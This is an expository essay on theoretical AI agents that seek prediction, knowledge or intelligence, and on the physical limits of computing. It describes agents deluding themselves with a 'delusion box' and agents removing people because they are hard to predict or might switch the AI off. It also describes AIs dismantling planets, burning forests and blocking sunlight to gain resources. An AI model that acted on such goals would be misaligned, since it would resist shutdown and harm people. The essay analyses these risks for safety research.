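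An AI that wants only to predict well may influence what it predicts without planning to. *Predictors as Agents* argues that systems that learn only to predict, as language models do at first, can end up behaving like agents. Its example is a system trained to predict the video from a camera in an AI lab. If researchers consult it before they hire someone or choose a research direction, its predictions affect what the camera later records. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* adds that the system doesn't need a detailed model of itself. It could make self-fulfilling forecasts just because it believed in "superpredictors" whose forecasts come true.

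A mortal prediction-seeking agent could also escape its dilemma by simplifying the world. It could then keep watching for danger and still make few errors, because nothing complicated would be left to see. People are hard to predict and might switch the AI off, so it would have two reasons to get rid of them. The result could be as bad as the one Özkural described, although the AI would be removing things it found hard to predict rather than using them to build a bigger brain.

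That would be much more work than programming a box. An AI that could make itself safe enough in a bunker would have little reason to rearrange a planet. The danger is greatest when the AI has a long horizon, can't hide from the things that threaten it, and is powerful enough to remove them.

### Why animals don't stay in dark rooms

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem in theories of the brain. The *free-energy principle*, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to minimise free energy, a quantity that puts an upper limit on surprise. "Surprise" here means how improbable a sensation is according to the creature's own model of the world. Critics object that such a creature should find a dark, unchanging room and never leave, yet most animals explore and many play.

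*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Being in the dark carries 6.6 bits of surprise for a creature whose model gives darkness a probability of 1%, but only about 0.01 bits for a cave animal whose model gives it 99%. Most animals have evolved to expect busy surroundings, so they find a dark room surprising and leave.

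Chris Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this reply makes the theory true by definition, because the right expectations could explain any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the last realises that the blob is an elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a robot designer, would select the model with the least surprise on average. The philosopher Andy Clark objects that this assumes the robots have a particular job.

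Thornton's worry matters more for AI than for animals, because evolution hasn't given an AI any expectations. Ring and Orseau's agent can start with the universal prior, which favours simple worlds, and a row of zeros is about as simple as a world can look. Designers could make an AI expect a busy city full of people, and it would then try to stay in one or create one. But that expectation would work like an extra goal, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls such expectations "prior preferences". An AI that avoided the dark room because of them would no longer want only to predict well.

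Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply differently in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that an agent that minimises its prediction errors over the long term will be curious, because exploring now can prevent errors later. This is convincing for an animal, which eventually has to leave the room to eat. An agent with a reliable delusion box has no later errors to prevent, so it would explore only to keep itself safe.

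### Scoring the model instead of the inputs

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, compares the delusion box to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. To stop agents from deluding themselves, Hibbard proposes a *model-based utility function*, which calculates the agent's score from its model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. He explains that he doesn't become a meth addict because he can predict from his own model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

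A prediction-seeking agent could use the same remedy. Its designers could score it on the weather in Oslo, as its model represents it, rather than on its thermometer's readings. Covering the thermometer would gain it nothing, because its model would still contain changing weather that it was failing to predict. The remedy works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard accepts this, but replies that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems. For example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

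But the remedy would give the AI a reason to expand. An agent that can't score well just by predicting zeros has to predict a complicated world, which takes sensors and computers. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* points out that real agents can only approximate the ideal calculation, and should be able to predict that more resources would raise their future scores. The remedy also wouldn't stop the AI from simplifying the world. Breaking the thermometer wouldn't help an AI scored on predicting Oslo's weather, but making the weather the same every day would help a lot, if the AI could do it.

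## Would an AI that wants knowledge ever have enough?

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent gains little from a row of zeros, because its goal is to find observations that reveal which world it is in. Orseau proposed this *knowledge-seeking agent* in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an alternative to AIXI, which depends on a teacher to decide what earns a reward. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, since its only goal is to explore its world completely. It is the closest formal counterpart to Özkural's AI that tries to hold as much truthful information as it can.

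### Ruling out worlds

As in Solomonoff's method, the agent drops every program whose predictions prove wrong. In the version that Ring and Orseau describe, the agent's score is the negative of the total weight of the remaining programs, so it rises as the agent rules out possible worlds. Only the score a fixed number of steps ahead counts, so what matters is how much the agent knows by then, not how soon it learns it.

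Suppose eight worlds are equally likely. An experiment with the same result in all eight leaves the score at −1. One that separates one world from the other seven raises it to −0.78 on average, and one that splits the eight into two groups of four raises it to −0.5, so the agent prefers the even split.

Most agents have to divide their time between using what they know and finding out more. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, knowledge-seeking agents don't face this choice and can concentrate on exploring.

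The delusion box doesn't tempt this agent. Once the agent knows that the box exists, watching its output can't rule out any of the remaining possible worlds, because the box would show the same thing in all of them. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can't create new knowledge by manipulating its inputs, since it already knows what it would put there. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake, though he wasn't certain.

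Ring and Orseau make the slightly weaker claim that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it could still try the box a few times to find out what it does. The argument also assumes a good memory, because an agent that forgot what it had programmed could surprise itself.

The agent still has a reason to protect itself, since it can't choose informative actions after something has rewritten its code. But it can't earn a high score just by staying intact, as a prediction-seeking agent in its box can. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it was the only one of their four that behaved as its designers intended. They were judging whether it would deceive itself, not whether people near it would be safe.

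### Why noise looks like news

Orseau's 2011 agent works properly only in worlds without randomness. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent might watch static on a television forever, and that one could call this a kind of self-delusion.

The agent looks for observations it considers improbable. In a deterministic world, these always teach it something, because an observation can be improbable only if the agent doesn't know which world it is in. If the world involves chance, an observation can also be improbable because nobody could have predicted it, as with each new pattern of static on a screen.

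Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by scoring the agent on *information gain*, the drop in its uncertainty about which world it is in. The first line below gives the gain from one observation, and the second gives the gain that the agent expects before it looks:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e)$$

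$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} \sum_{e} \nu(e)\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

- e is an observation, and ν (nu) is a possible world.
- w is the agent's set of beliefs, and w with the subscript ν is the probability that it gives to the world ν.
- Ent is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely worlds and 10 bits for 1,024.
- ν(e) is the probability of the observation if ν is the true world.
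- ξ(e) (xi) is the agent's overall probability for the observation, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible.

An observation is worth looking for to the extent that its probability differs between the possible worlds. If its probability is the same in all of them, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to learn nothing.

To see the difference, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The table compares the expected surprise of the next toss, which one version of the older agent counts, with the information gain.

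| What the agent knows | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| The coin is two-headed | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 0.31 of the 0.81 bits are information about the coin, and the other 0.5 come from chance. Once the agents learn that the coin is fair, the older agent values tossing it more than before, while the repaired agent no longer values tossing it.

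In *AIXIJS* (2016), Aslanides tested both kinds of agent in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that they differ from a standard reward-seeking agent only in how they score outcomes. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a tile that gave off random signals next to the starting position. Two versions of the older agent stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-gain agent ignored it and explored the maze.

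A second test had no such tile but had a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. Each agent had 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results of 50 runs. When the agents had to learn about every tile separately, the information-gain agent visited 98.8% of the tiles it could reach, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the two older versions.

These are small demonstrations, and one result remains unexplained. In a related test, the agents that watched noise collected more reward than an agent built to seek reward. They did well because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, but Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. A software bug seemed possible but unlikely.

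### How much is there to learn?

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that information gains add up on average. The total an agent expects to gain therefore can't exceed its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy. If it is trying to find out which of 1,024 equally likely worlds it is in, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no experiments that each halve the list would supply all 10, and every action after that would be worth exactly zero to it.

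Aslanides saw this happen in another version of the maze, where the agents already knew the layout and had only to find the dispenser. It could be in at most 100 places, so they had at most 6.6 bits to learn. Once the information-gain agent had found the dispenser, it had no reason to prefer one action to another, so it moved at random. It visited only 77.2% of the maze on average because it sometimes found the dispenser early.

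An AI that wants a finite amount of knowledge can still spend a very long time pursuing it. Most experiments are noisy, so they reduce uncertainty without removing it. If an agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and each year of work halves what remains, it gains 5 bits in the first year, 2.5 in the second and about 0.01 in the tenth, but it never finishes. A person would stop when the gains no longer justified the trouble, but an agent that values only knowledge would continue because it has no other use for its time.

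An agent that wants a finite amount of knowledge can also have a reason to acquire more resources if it wants that knowledge soon. Suppose one laboratory can extract 1 bit per day and the agent counts only what it will know in five days. By then it would know 5 of the 10 bits with one laboratory and all 10 with two, so it has a reason to build the second even though the total amount to learn hasn't changed.

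Under the universal prior, there is no limit to how much information the agent can expect to gain, because the prior's entropy is infinite. A world whose shortest description is K bits long has a weight of 2^(-K), and learning that it is the true world yields K bits. The entropy is therefore the average description length, apart from a small correction. Each extra bit halves the weight of a single world but nearly doubles the number of worlds, so long descriptions keep a considerable share of the total weight.

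A simplified example shows how the average can be infinite. Suppose that all the worlds of length L together have a probability of 1/(L(L + 1)). That gives 1/2 to length 1, 1/6 to length 2, 1/12 to length 3 and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. The average length is

$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{12} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

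and this sum grows without limit.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, make the entropy finite by using a slightly steeper prior, with weights proportional to 2 to the power of −K(1 + ε) for any ε above zero. In the simplified example, an ε of 0.1 lowers the average length to about 2.4 bits. A small technical choice that designers might make for convenience can therefore determine whether the agent's expected appetite is finite.

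The agent may learn only a finite amount even when the entropy is infinite. In a deterministic world with a 1,000-bit description, it can gain at most 1,000 bits, for the same reason that a prediction-seeking agent makes at most about 1,000 errors there. But however much the knowledge-seeking agent has learned, it can't rule out that the world is far more complicated than anything it has seen.

The limit for a finite-entropy prior also applies only to the information an agent expects to gain, not the amount it actually gains. Suppose an agent assigns 99% probability to one world and 1% to another. Its uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, but if it learns that the second world is the true one, it gains 6.6 bits, measured by how far its beliefs have moved, as Sun and colleagues do.

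Some uncertainty always remains, because there are always hypotheses that can't be tested yet. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment can refute this before Tuesday, and after that the same hypothesis can be made about the following Tuesday. An agent with a universal prior can therefore always learn something just by surviving and continuing to look, although the expected gain from any one such hypothesis is tiny.

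Sun and colleagues consider a coin that could have any bias, and show that the information an agent can expect to gain from tossing it grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tosses. The first 100 tosses yield about 2.7 bits, 10,000 yield 6.0 and a million yield 9.4. In the long run, each further bit takes three times as many new tosses as the agent has already made.

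The agent's senses also limit how much it can learn in a fixed time. It can learn at most a million bits per second from a camera that delivers a million bits per second, whatever the agent's prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines knowledge-seeking agents with a finite lifetime, which keeps the total they can learn finite. But such an agent can raise its limit by adding sensors, which takes materials.

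### Would curiosity kill it?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents which explore thoroughly enough will eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves. Their theorem is about reward-seeking agents with a strong guarantee called *asymptotic optimality*. Whichever computable world such an agent is in, it will eventually do as well as anything could from its current position. The proof runs roughly as follows:

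1. Suppose that the agent tries some plan a certain number of times and then never again.
2. There is a computable world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring perfect rewards forever.
3. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to try again.
4. The same reasoning applies after every further try, and to every plan. The agent therefore tries everything infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps coming up.
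5. If one of the plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and keeps falling towards zero.

The theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that nothing the agent does can permanently secure nearly perfect rewards. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to cause it. An advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities too. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

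The result covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, not only its own destruction. Such an agent with repeated opportunities to burn down a city will eventually either do so or lose the ability to. The theorem does not specify when this will happen, and it could take an extremely long time.

The claim by Orseau and colleagues that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps is compatible with the result of Cohen and colleagues, because the two concern different goals. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss do explore by seeking information gain, but an agent that wants reward might enter a trap in case the reward inside is very high. An agent that wants only information would see no value in entering a trap where every observation is the same, since it would learn nothing there. Cohen and colleagues' proof also fails for a pure information-seeker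 with finite entropy, because such an agent cannot expect large information gains forever in any world.

How far ahead the agent plans also matters. Suppose jumping into a volcano would teach it 5 bits and then end its learning, while each step outside teaches it 1 bit. If it plans a burst of exactly ten steps, it does best to explore for nine and jump on the tenth, learning 14 bits instead of 10. The two agents mentioned above explore in limited bursts like this. An agent that instead looked ten steps ahead at every step would keep postponing the jump until the volcano was the only thing left to learn from.

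A knowledge-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it expects. If it has never seen quicksand, it may walk into it. So it isn't safe, though it is probably safer than the agents in the theorem.

A steeper prior doesn't solve the problem for the reward-seekers. The 2019 agent explores less and less often as its expected information gain falls to zero, but it could still explore infinitely many times. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring for good, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

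Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be human. The more information Mentee expects to gain by exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over decisions. However, this design doesn't guarantee finding the best possible behaviour, and it is only as safe as the way the mentor explores.

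### Curiosity in systems that people can build

Exact information gain requires an agent to keep track of every possible world, so practical systems need a substitute. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding *compression progress*. The agent stores its observations in compressed form, and whenever it finds a better way to compress them, its reward is the number of bits saved:

$$\text{reward} = \text{bits needed before learning} - \text{bits needed after learning}$$

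If an agent has stored a planet's positions in 10,000 bits and then discovers an orbit that describes them in 500, it earns a reward of 9,500. It earns nothing for static, which can't be compressed, or for a familiar clock, whose ticks it has already compressed. Aslanides describes this reward as closely related to the older agent's preference for improbable observations, but only the older agent would keep watching the detuned television.

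Compression progress has its own weakness, which is that the reward for finding a law can grow with the amount of data stored. A law that halves the size of the record saves 500 bits if the agent has stored 1,000 bits, and 500,000 if it has stored a million. An agent that could choose when to learn might therefore hoard data first and look for the law later. It could also make up puzzles, scramble them with a simple rule, forget the rule and earn a reward for finding it again. Orseau's argument that knowledge can't be faked doesn't apply to an agent that can forget.

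Many experiments have used an even simpler substitute, the error in the agent's predictions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for this error in 54 environments, including Atari games. Many of the agents learned to play quite well without being rewarded for their score, because dying sends a player back to scenes it already knows. The 2011 flaw reappeared in these trained neural networks when the researchers added a television to a maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. The agents learned much more slowly, although some still reached the goal eventually.

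More recent work uses curiosity to help train language models. In *CDE*, Runpeng Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and adding two bonuses. One bonus favoured responses to which the model assigned a low probability. The other favoured cases in which several estimates of how well the model would do differed. Scores on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, were about 3 points higher than with the same training without the bonuses.

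In that system, the curiosity bonuses are a means of helping the model find correct answers. Rewarding only unlikely responses would favour gibberish. Even the Atari agents had a narrow form of curiosity, since their only reward concerned the next few frames of a game. These experiments show that curiosity can produce competent exploration, but they provide little evidence about what a far more capable system would do if its only goal were knowledge.

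### What the experiments would use up

An AI that wants knowledge would need laboratories, sensors and things to study. Information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs before and after an experiment, so the formula has no term for what happens to the thing being studied. The agent would prefer watching a forest grow to burning it down only if it expected to learn more from watching.

As with the volcano, an agent that looks far ahead has some reason to wait, because it can't study a living forest after burning it. Suppose it would learn 1,000 bits by burning the forest, and it values information 10% less for each year of delay. It would wait another year only if it would learn more than 100 bits by watching the forest during that year. As the forest became familiar, the yearly gain would fall below 100 bits, and the agent would burn it.

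An AI that wants knowledge might not need to burn every forest to learn how forests burn. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it could learn most of what it wanted to know about other fires from one. That would protect common things better than unique ones, because the AI couldn't learn about a unique thing by testing another of the same kind.

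The agent would also pursue unimportant facts, because it would value a bit of information about the position of a grain of sand as much as a bit about the laws of physics. It would probably study the laws first if they offered more bits for less effort, but afterward it would have the same reason as Bostrom's imaginary AI to count the sand on Boracay.

Things the agent already understood would be in a different kind of danger, because it could still use them as resources. After learning everything it could from a forest, it could still use the wood and build another telescope on the land. People may or may not stay interesting enough to escape this, but the reward gives the agent no other reason to spare them.

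## How much matter and energy could intelligence use?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), and AI used only part of the data centres' electricity. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, though Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the IEA's projection as roughly 1,000 TWh.

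The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so in about 5 billionths of a second it releases as much energy as data centres use in a year. An AI that used all of the Sun's energy, as Özkural imagined, would have about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as today's data centres. Their power would have to double 53 times to reach that level. At the pace the IEA projects, this would take about 270 years. In the speed explosion described earlier, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, it would take just under four years.

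Manufacturing would probably prevent anything that fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. The IEA already reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Taking Mercury apart

An AI might capture the Sun's energy with a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how a civilisation could build one from material taken from Mercury. Pulling the planet apart would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

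Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the energy goes to launching rock into space, where automated factories spend five years turning it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. If half of the planet's material is usable, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

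The swarm grows exponentially as long as each collector supplies enough energy to build more than one new collector, and this feedback matters more than the exact figures. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, asking what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Because they assume that machines will be able to do any task without human help, they show that the project is physically possible, but not that an AI could manage it soon.

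The delay would deter an impatient AI. One that cared only about the next four years would have no reason to start building collectors, because the first ones take five years to make.

### The price of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum price for one basic step in computing. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains that the bit's old value has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. The least energy that this takes is

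$$E = kT \ln 2$$

- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
- T is the temperature of the surroundings, in kelvin.
- ln 2 is about 0.69.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the Sun's output could power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

An AI could take many more steps than that, because a computer doesn't have to erase anything to calculate. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly. The computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to where it started. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that even a reversible computer has to erase bits when it clears new memory and when it corrects errors. No computer is free of errors, so every computer needs some energy.

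Lloyd also found that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules if all of its mass is counted as energy, so it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Packed into a litre, it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this computer. To use all of its mass, it would have to become a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Even if this laptop-sized computer made only one error in ten billion operations, getting rid of the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

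These figures suggest that an AI would run short of power long before it ran short of matter. If ordinary matter computed at Lloyd's rate and erased a bit at every operation, the Sun could power only about 13,000 tonnes of it. To run a computer with the mass of the Earth at that rate on solar power, the AI would have to erase less than one bit in every 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. It could therefore use the Earth's matter for processing only if its computers were almost perfectly reversible, though it could use the matter as memory or building material either way.

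### Shells around a star

An AI that used the Sun's full output would also have to radiate that energy away as heat. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so the AI would need 8 × 10²³ square metres of surface. A sphere of that area centred on the Sun would have a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

Colder computers use less energy to erase each bit, but they also radiate heat much more slowly. Halving the temperature doubles the number of erasures and requires 16 times the surface area. A tenfold gain, at 30 kelvin, would require 10,000 times the surface area, and the sphere would reach almost six times as far out as Neptune.

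Robert Bradbury proposed building several shells, one inside another, and called the result a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and gives off its waste heat at a lower temperature. The next shell runs on that heat, and so on outwards. If every shell were a perfect heat engine, the total number of erasures a second would be

$$\frac{P}{k \ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{outer}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{star}}}\right)$$

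where P is the star's power, and the two temperatures are those of the outermost shell and the star's surface. The shells in between cancel out. With one shell at 600 kelvin and another at 300, the inner one would do 47% of the erasing and the outer one 53%, and together they would do exactly as much as a single perfect shell at 300. Extra shells are useful because real engines waste heat that another shell can catch, so they help an AI to approach the limit but don't raise it.

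### Beyond the solar system

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the swarm powers the launch of probes to every galaxy a probe could still reach. Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more probes from the material there. The table gives the number of galaxies within reach and how long the swarm would have to collect sunlight to power all the launches.

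| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies | Sunlight for 30-gram replicators | Sunlight for 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

They allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of the speed of light, because a speck of dust could destroy a probe at that speed.

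The six hours in their title depend on the size of the replicator. They chose 30 grams partly by analogy with acorns, since even the smallest, at about a gram, can grow into an oak. The 500 tonnes come from a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe, which would need 500 years to copy itself. The difference between hours and thousands of years would matter to people watching, but it is negligible beside the billions of years the probes would spend travelling.

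An intelligence maximiser's reasons for wanting another galaxy are less obvious. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies apart, and Sandberg and colleagues expect typical galaxy clusters to be cut off from one another in about 120 billion years. This wouldn't matter to an AI that wanted the most intelligence in total, because it would count even minds it could never contact. But an AI that wanted only its own intelligence to grow couldn't use a computer that it couldn't reach.

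Even an AI that cared only about its own mind would have some reason to send probes, because it could have the matter sent back. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that by converting some of the mass into thrust, a civilisation could bring home up to about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, a group of galaxy clusters. That is 7.7% of all the mass within reach, and the rest would be used up or lost on the journeys. If thinly spread gas and dark matter can't serve as fuel, the civilisation could bring home only about a hundredth as much.

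### What the extra computing buys

All of these figures measure computing, and more computing isn't necessarily more intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Hutter similarly says of software that many AI methods give better answers the longer they run, but in realistic learning problems they level off before reaching the best answer.

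Some tasks also limit how well anyone can do them. Hutter imagines a world containing only noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so nobody there could become any cleverer after learning it, however fast the computers were. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game might take most of the matter in the universe. He thinks the universe probably doesn't contain enough matter to do the same for Go. In a world of such games, an AI could keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it.

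Language models show how slowly the gains can come. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's error at predicting text fell roughly as

$$\text{error} \propto \text{computing}^{-0.05}$$

Halving the error then takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that implies an exponent of about 0.15, so halving the error takes only about 100 times as much computing.

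The two exponents differ more than the findings do because they describe different quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues first subtracted a minimum error of about 2.4 bits per token (a word or part of a word), which represents the unpredictability of the text itself. If a model's error is 2.8 bits, only 0.4 bits can be removed. A hundred times as much computing would halve that to 0.2, for a total error of 2.6 bits, and no amount of computing would bring the total below 2.4.

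An AI that ran today's hardware on the Sun's whole output would have 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much computing as today. With an exponent of 0.05, its error would fall to about a sixth. With 0.15, the part of the error above the floor would shrink by a factor of about 240. Both estimates extend the trends far beyond any data and leave out methods that nobody has invented yet.

Better methods might well matter more than additional power. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If that continued for 16 years, which is far from certain, the gain would match that of going from the power used by today's data centres to the Sun's entire output. Hutter calls this an *inward explosion*, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer. In an *outward explosion*, computers take over more and more matter without becoming more efficient.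 Hutter thinks an inward explosion would be interesting to people outside it, but an outward one would threaten them because they would have to compete for resources with something cleverer and could probably only flee.

Hutter expects expansion to follow the path of least resistance, so an AI might grow inwards, by building better computers, for a long time before it needed another planet. But better computers would also make each additional tonne of matter more useful to an intelligence maximiser, so it would still have reason to acquire more.

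### A forecast that won't stretch

Returns are even poorer in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. If an AI measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, its errors need ten more doublings to reach that size, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, so the forecast lasts 20 days longer. Another thousandfold gain in precision adds another 20 days. Even if precision could increase by a factor of 7 × 10¹⁵, in step with the Sun's power, the forecast would last only about 105 days longer.

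Computing alone can't supply that precision. It has to come from measurement, so an AI that wanted to forecast the weather would soon need more thermometers. Hutter notes that if an agent speeds up while the world around it doesn't, it has more time to think about each observation but fewer observations. There may also be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he finds this much less clear.

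Small gains in intelligence could still be valuable in a contest. Hutter compares two highly intelligent agents to athletes who finish a split second apart in a race where the winner takes everything. He admits that nobody knows where humans stand on the Legg-Hutter scale. He doubts that they are close to the top but can't rule it out. If they were, a much larger computer would be somewhat cleverer than a person but not incomprehensible.

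### One mind or many

Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross the Earth's orbit, and no signal can travel faster. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, 10¹⁵ changes a second, a bit in a computer of that size could change 10¹⁸ times before a message arrived from the other side. If each part of the computer thought a million times as fast as a person, the wait would feel like 32 years, so the parts would work more like separate minds exchanging messages than like a single brain.

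Lloyd measures this by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time a bit takes to flip. Even for his one-litre computer, the ratio is about 10¹⁰, so most of the work has to happen in parallel. An AI can work this way if the task splits into separate pieces, as the search for a large prime number does. But if each step depends on the one before, extra computers on the far side of the Sun would sit idle until the earlier results arrived.

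An AI could stay a single mind by thinking slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation as large as a supercluster, where a message takes 326 million years to cross. If it thought slowly enough, it wouldn't notice the delay. Thinking slowly would suit an AI that wanted a high Legg-Hutter score, since speed alone doesn't raise it. It would be risky for an AI with rivals, because they could take its outer computers before it finished a thought.

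An AI that wanted to think fast and remain a single mind would have a reason to stay compact, though it could still use the surrounding matter for power, cooling and protection. An AI that wanted the most total intelligence would not have this reason, because it would accept becoming many minds.

### What would make it stop

As the premise about resources showed, an AI that values only intelligence will use more resources even when they improve it very little. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the AI left a gap in its swarm to let that light through, then with an exponent of 0.05 its error would be higher by about two parts in a hundred billion. Without the light, almost everything on Earth would die. The AI would still close the gap unless it gained something by leaving it open, because it values even that tiny improvement and doesn't value life on Earth.

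A ceiling on intelligence would remove this reason, but only if the AI could reach that ceiling. In Hutter's world of noughts and crosses, the player has nothing left to gain, while a chess player can always improve. Even an AI that had reached its ceiling might keep building computers to check, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, unless it was sure.

A cost would work if it were part of the goal. Suppose that an AI's intelligence is the square root of the c units of resources it uses, as in the earlier example, and that its goal subtracts a twentieth of a point for each unit:

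$$\sqrt{c} - \frac{c}{20}$$

This is highest when c is 100. With 200 units within reach, the AI would use 100 and leave the rest, because the next unit would add slightly less than it cost. At half the price, the AI would want 400 units. Electricity bills limit how much energy companies use today, but an AI that owned the Sun would have no bills, so its designers would have to impose the cost, or it would have to come from something else the AI valued.

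Distance would limit how much matter an AI gathers, even if the AI cared only about its own mind. Bringing a rock home from another galaxy uses up part of the rock. Beyond a certain distance nothing would be left on arrival, so the AI would leave that matter where it was.

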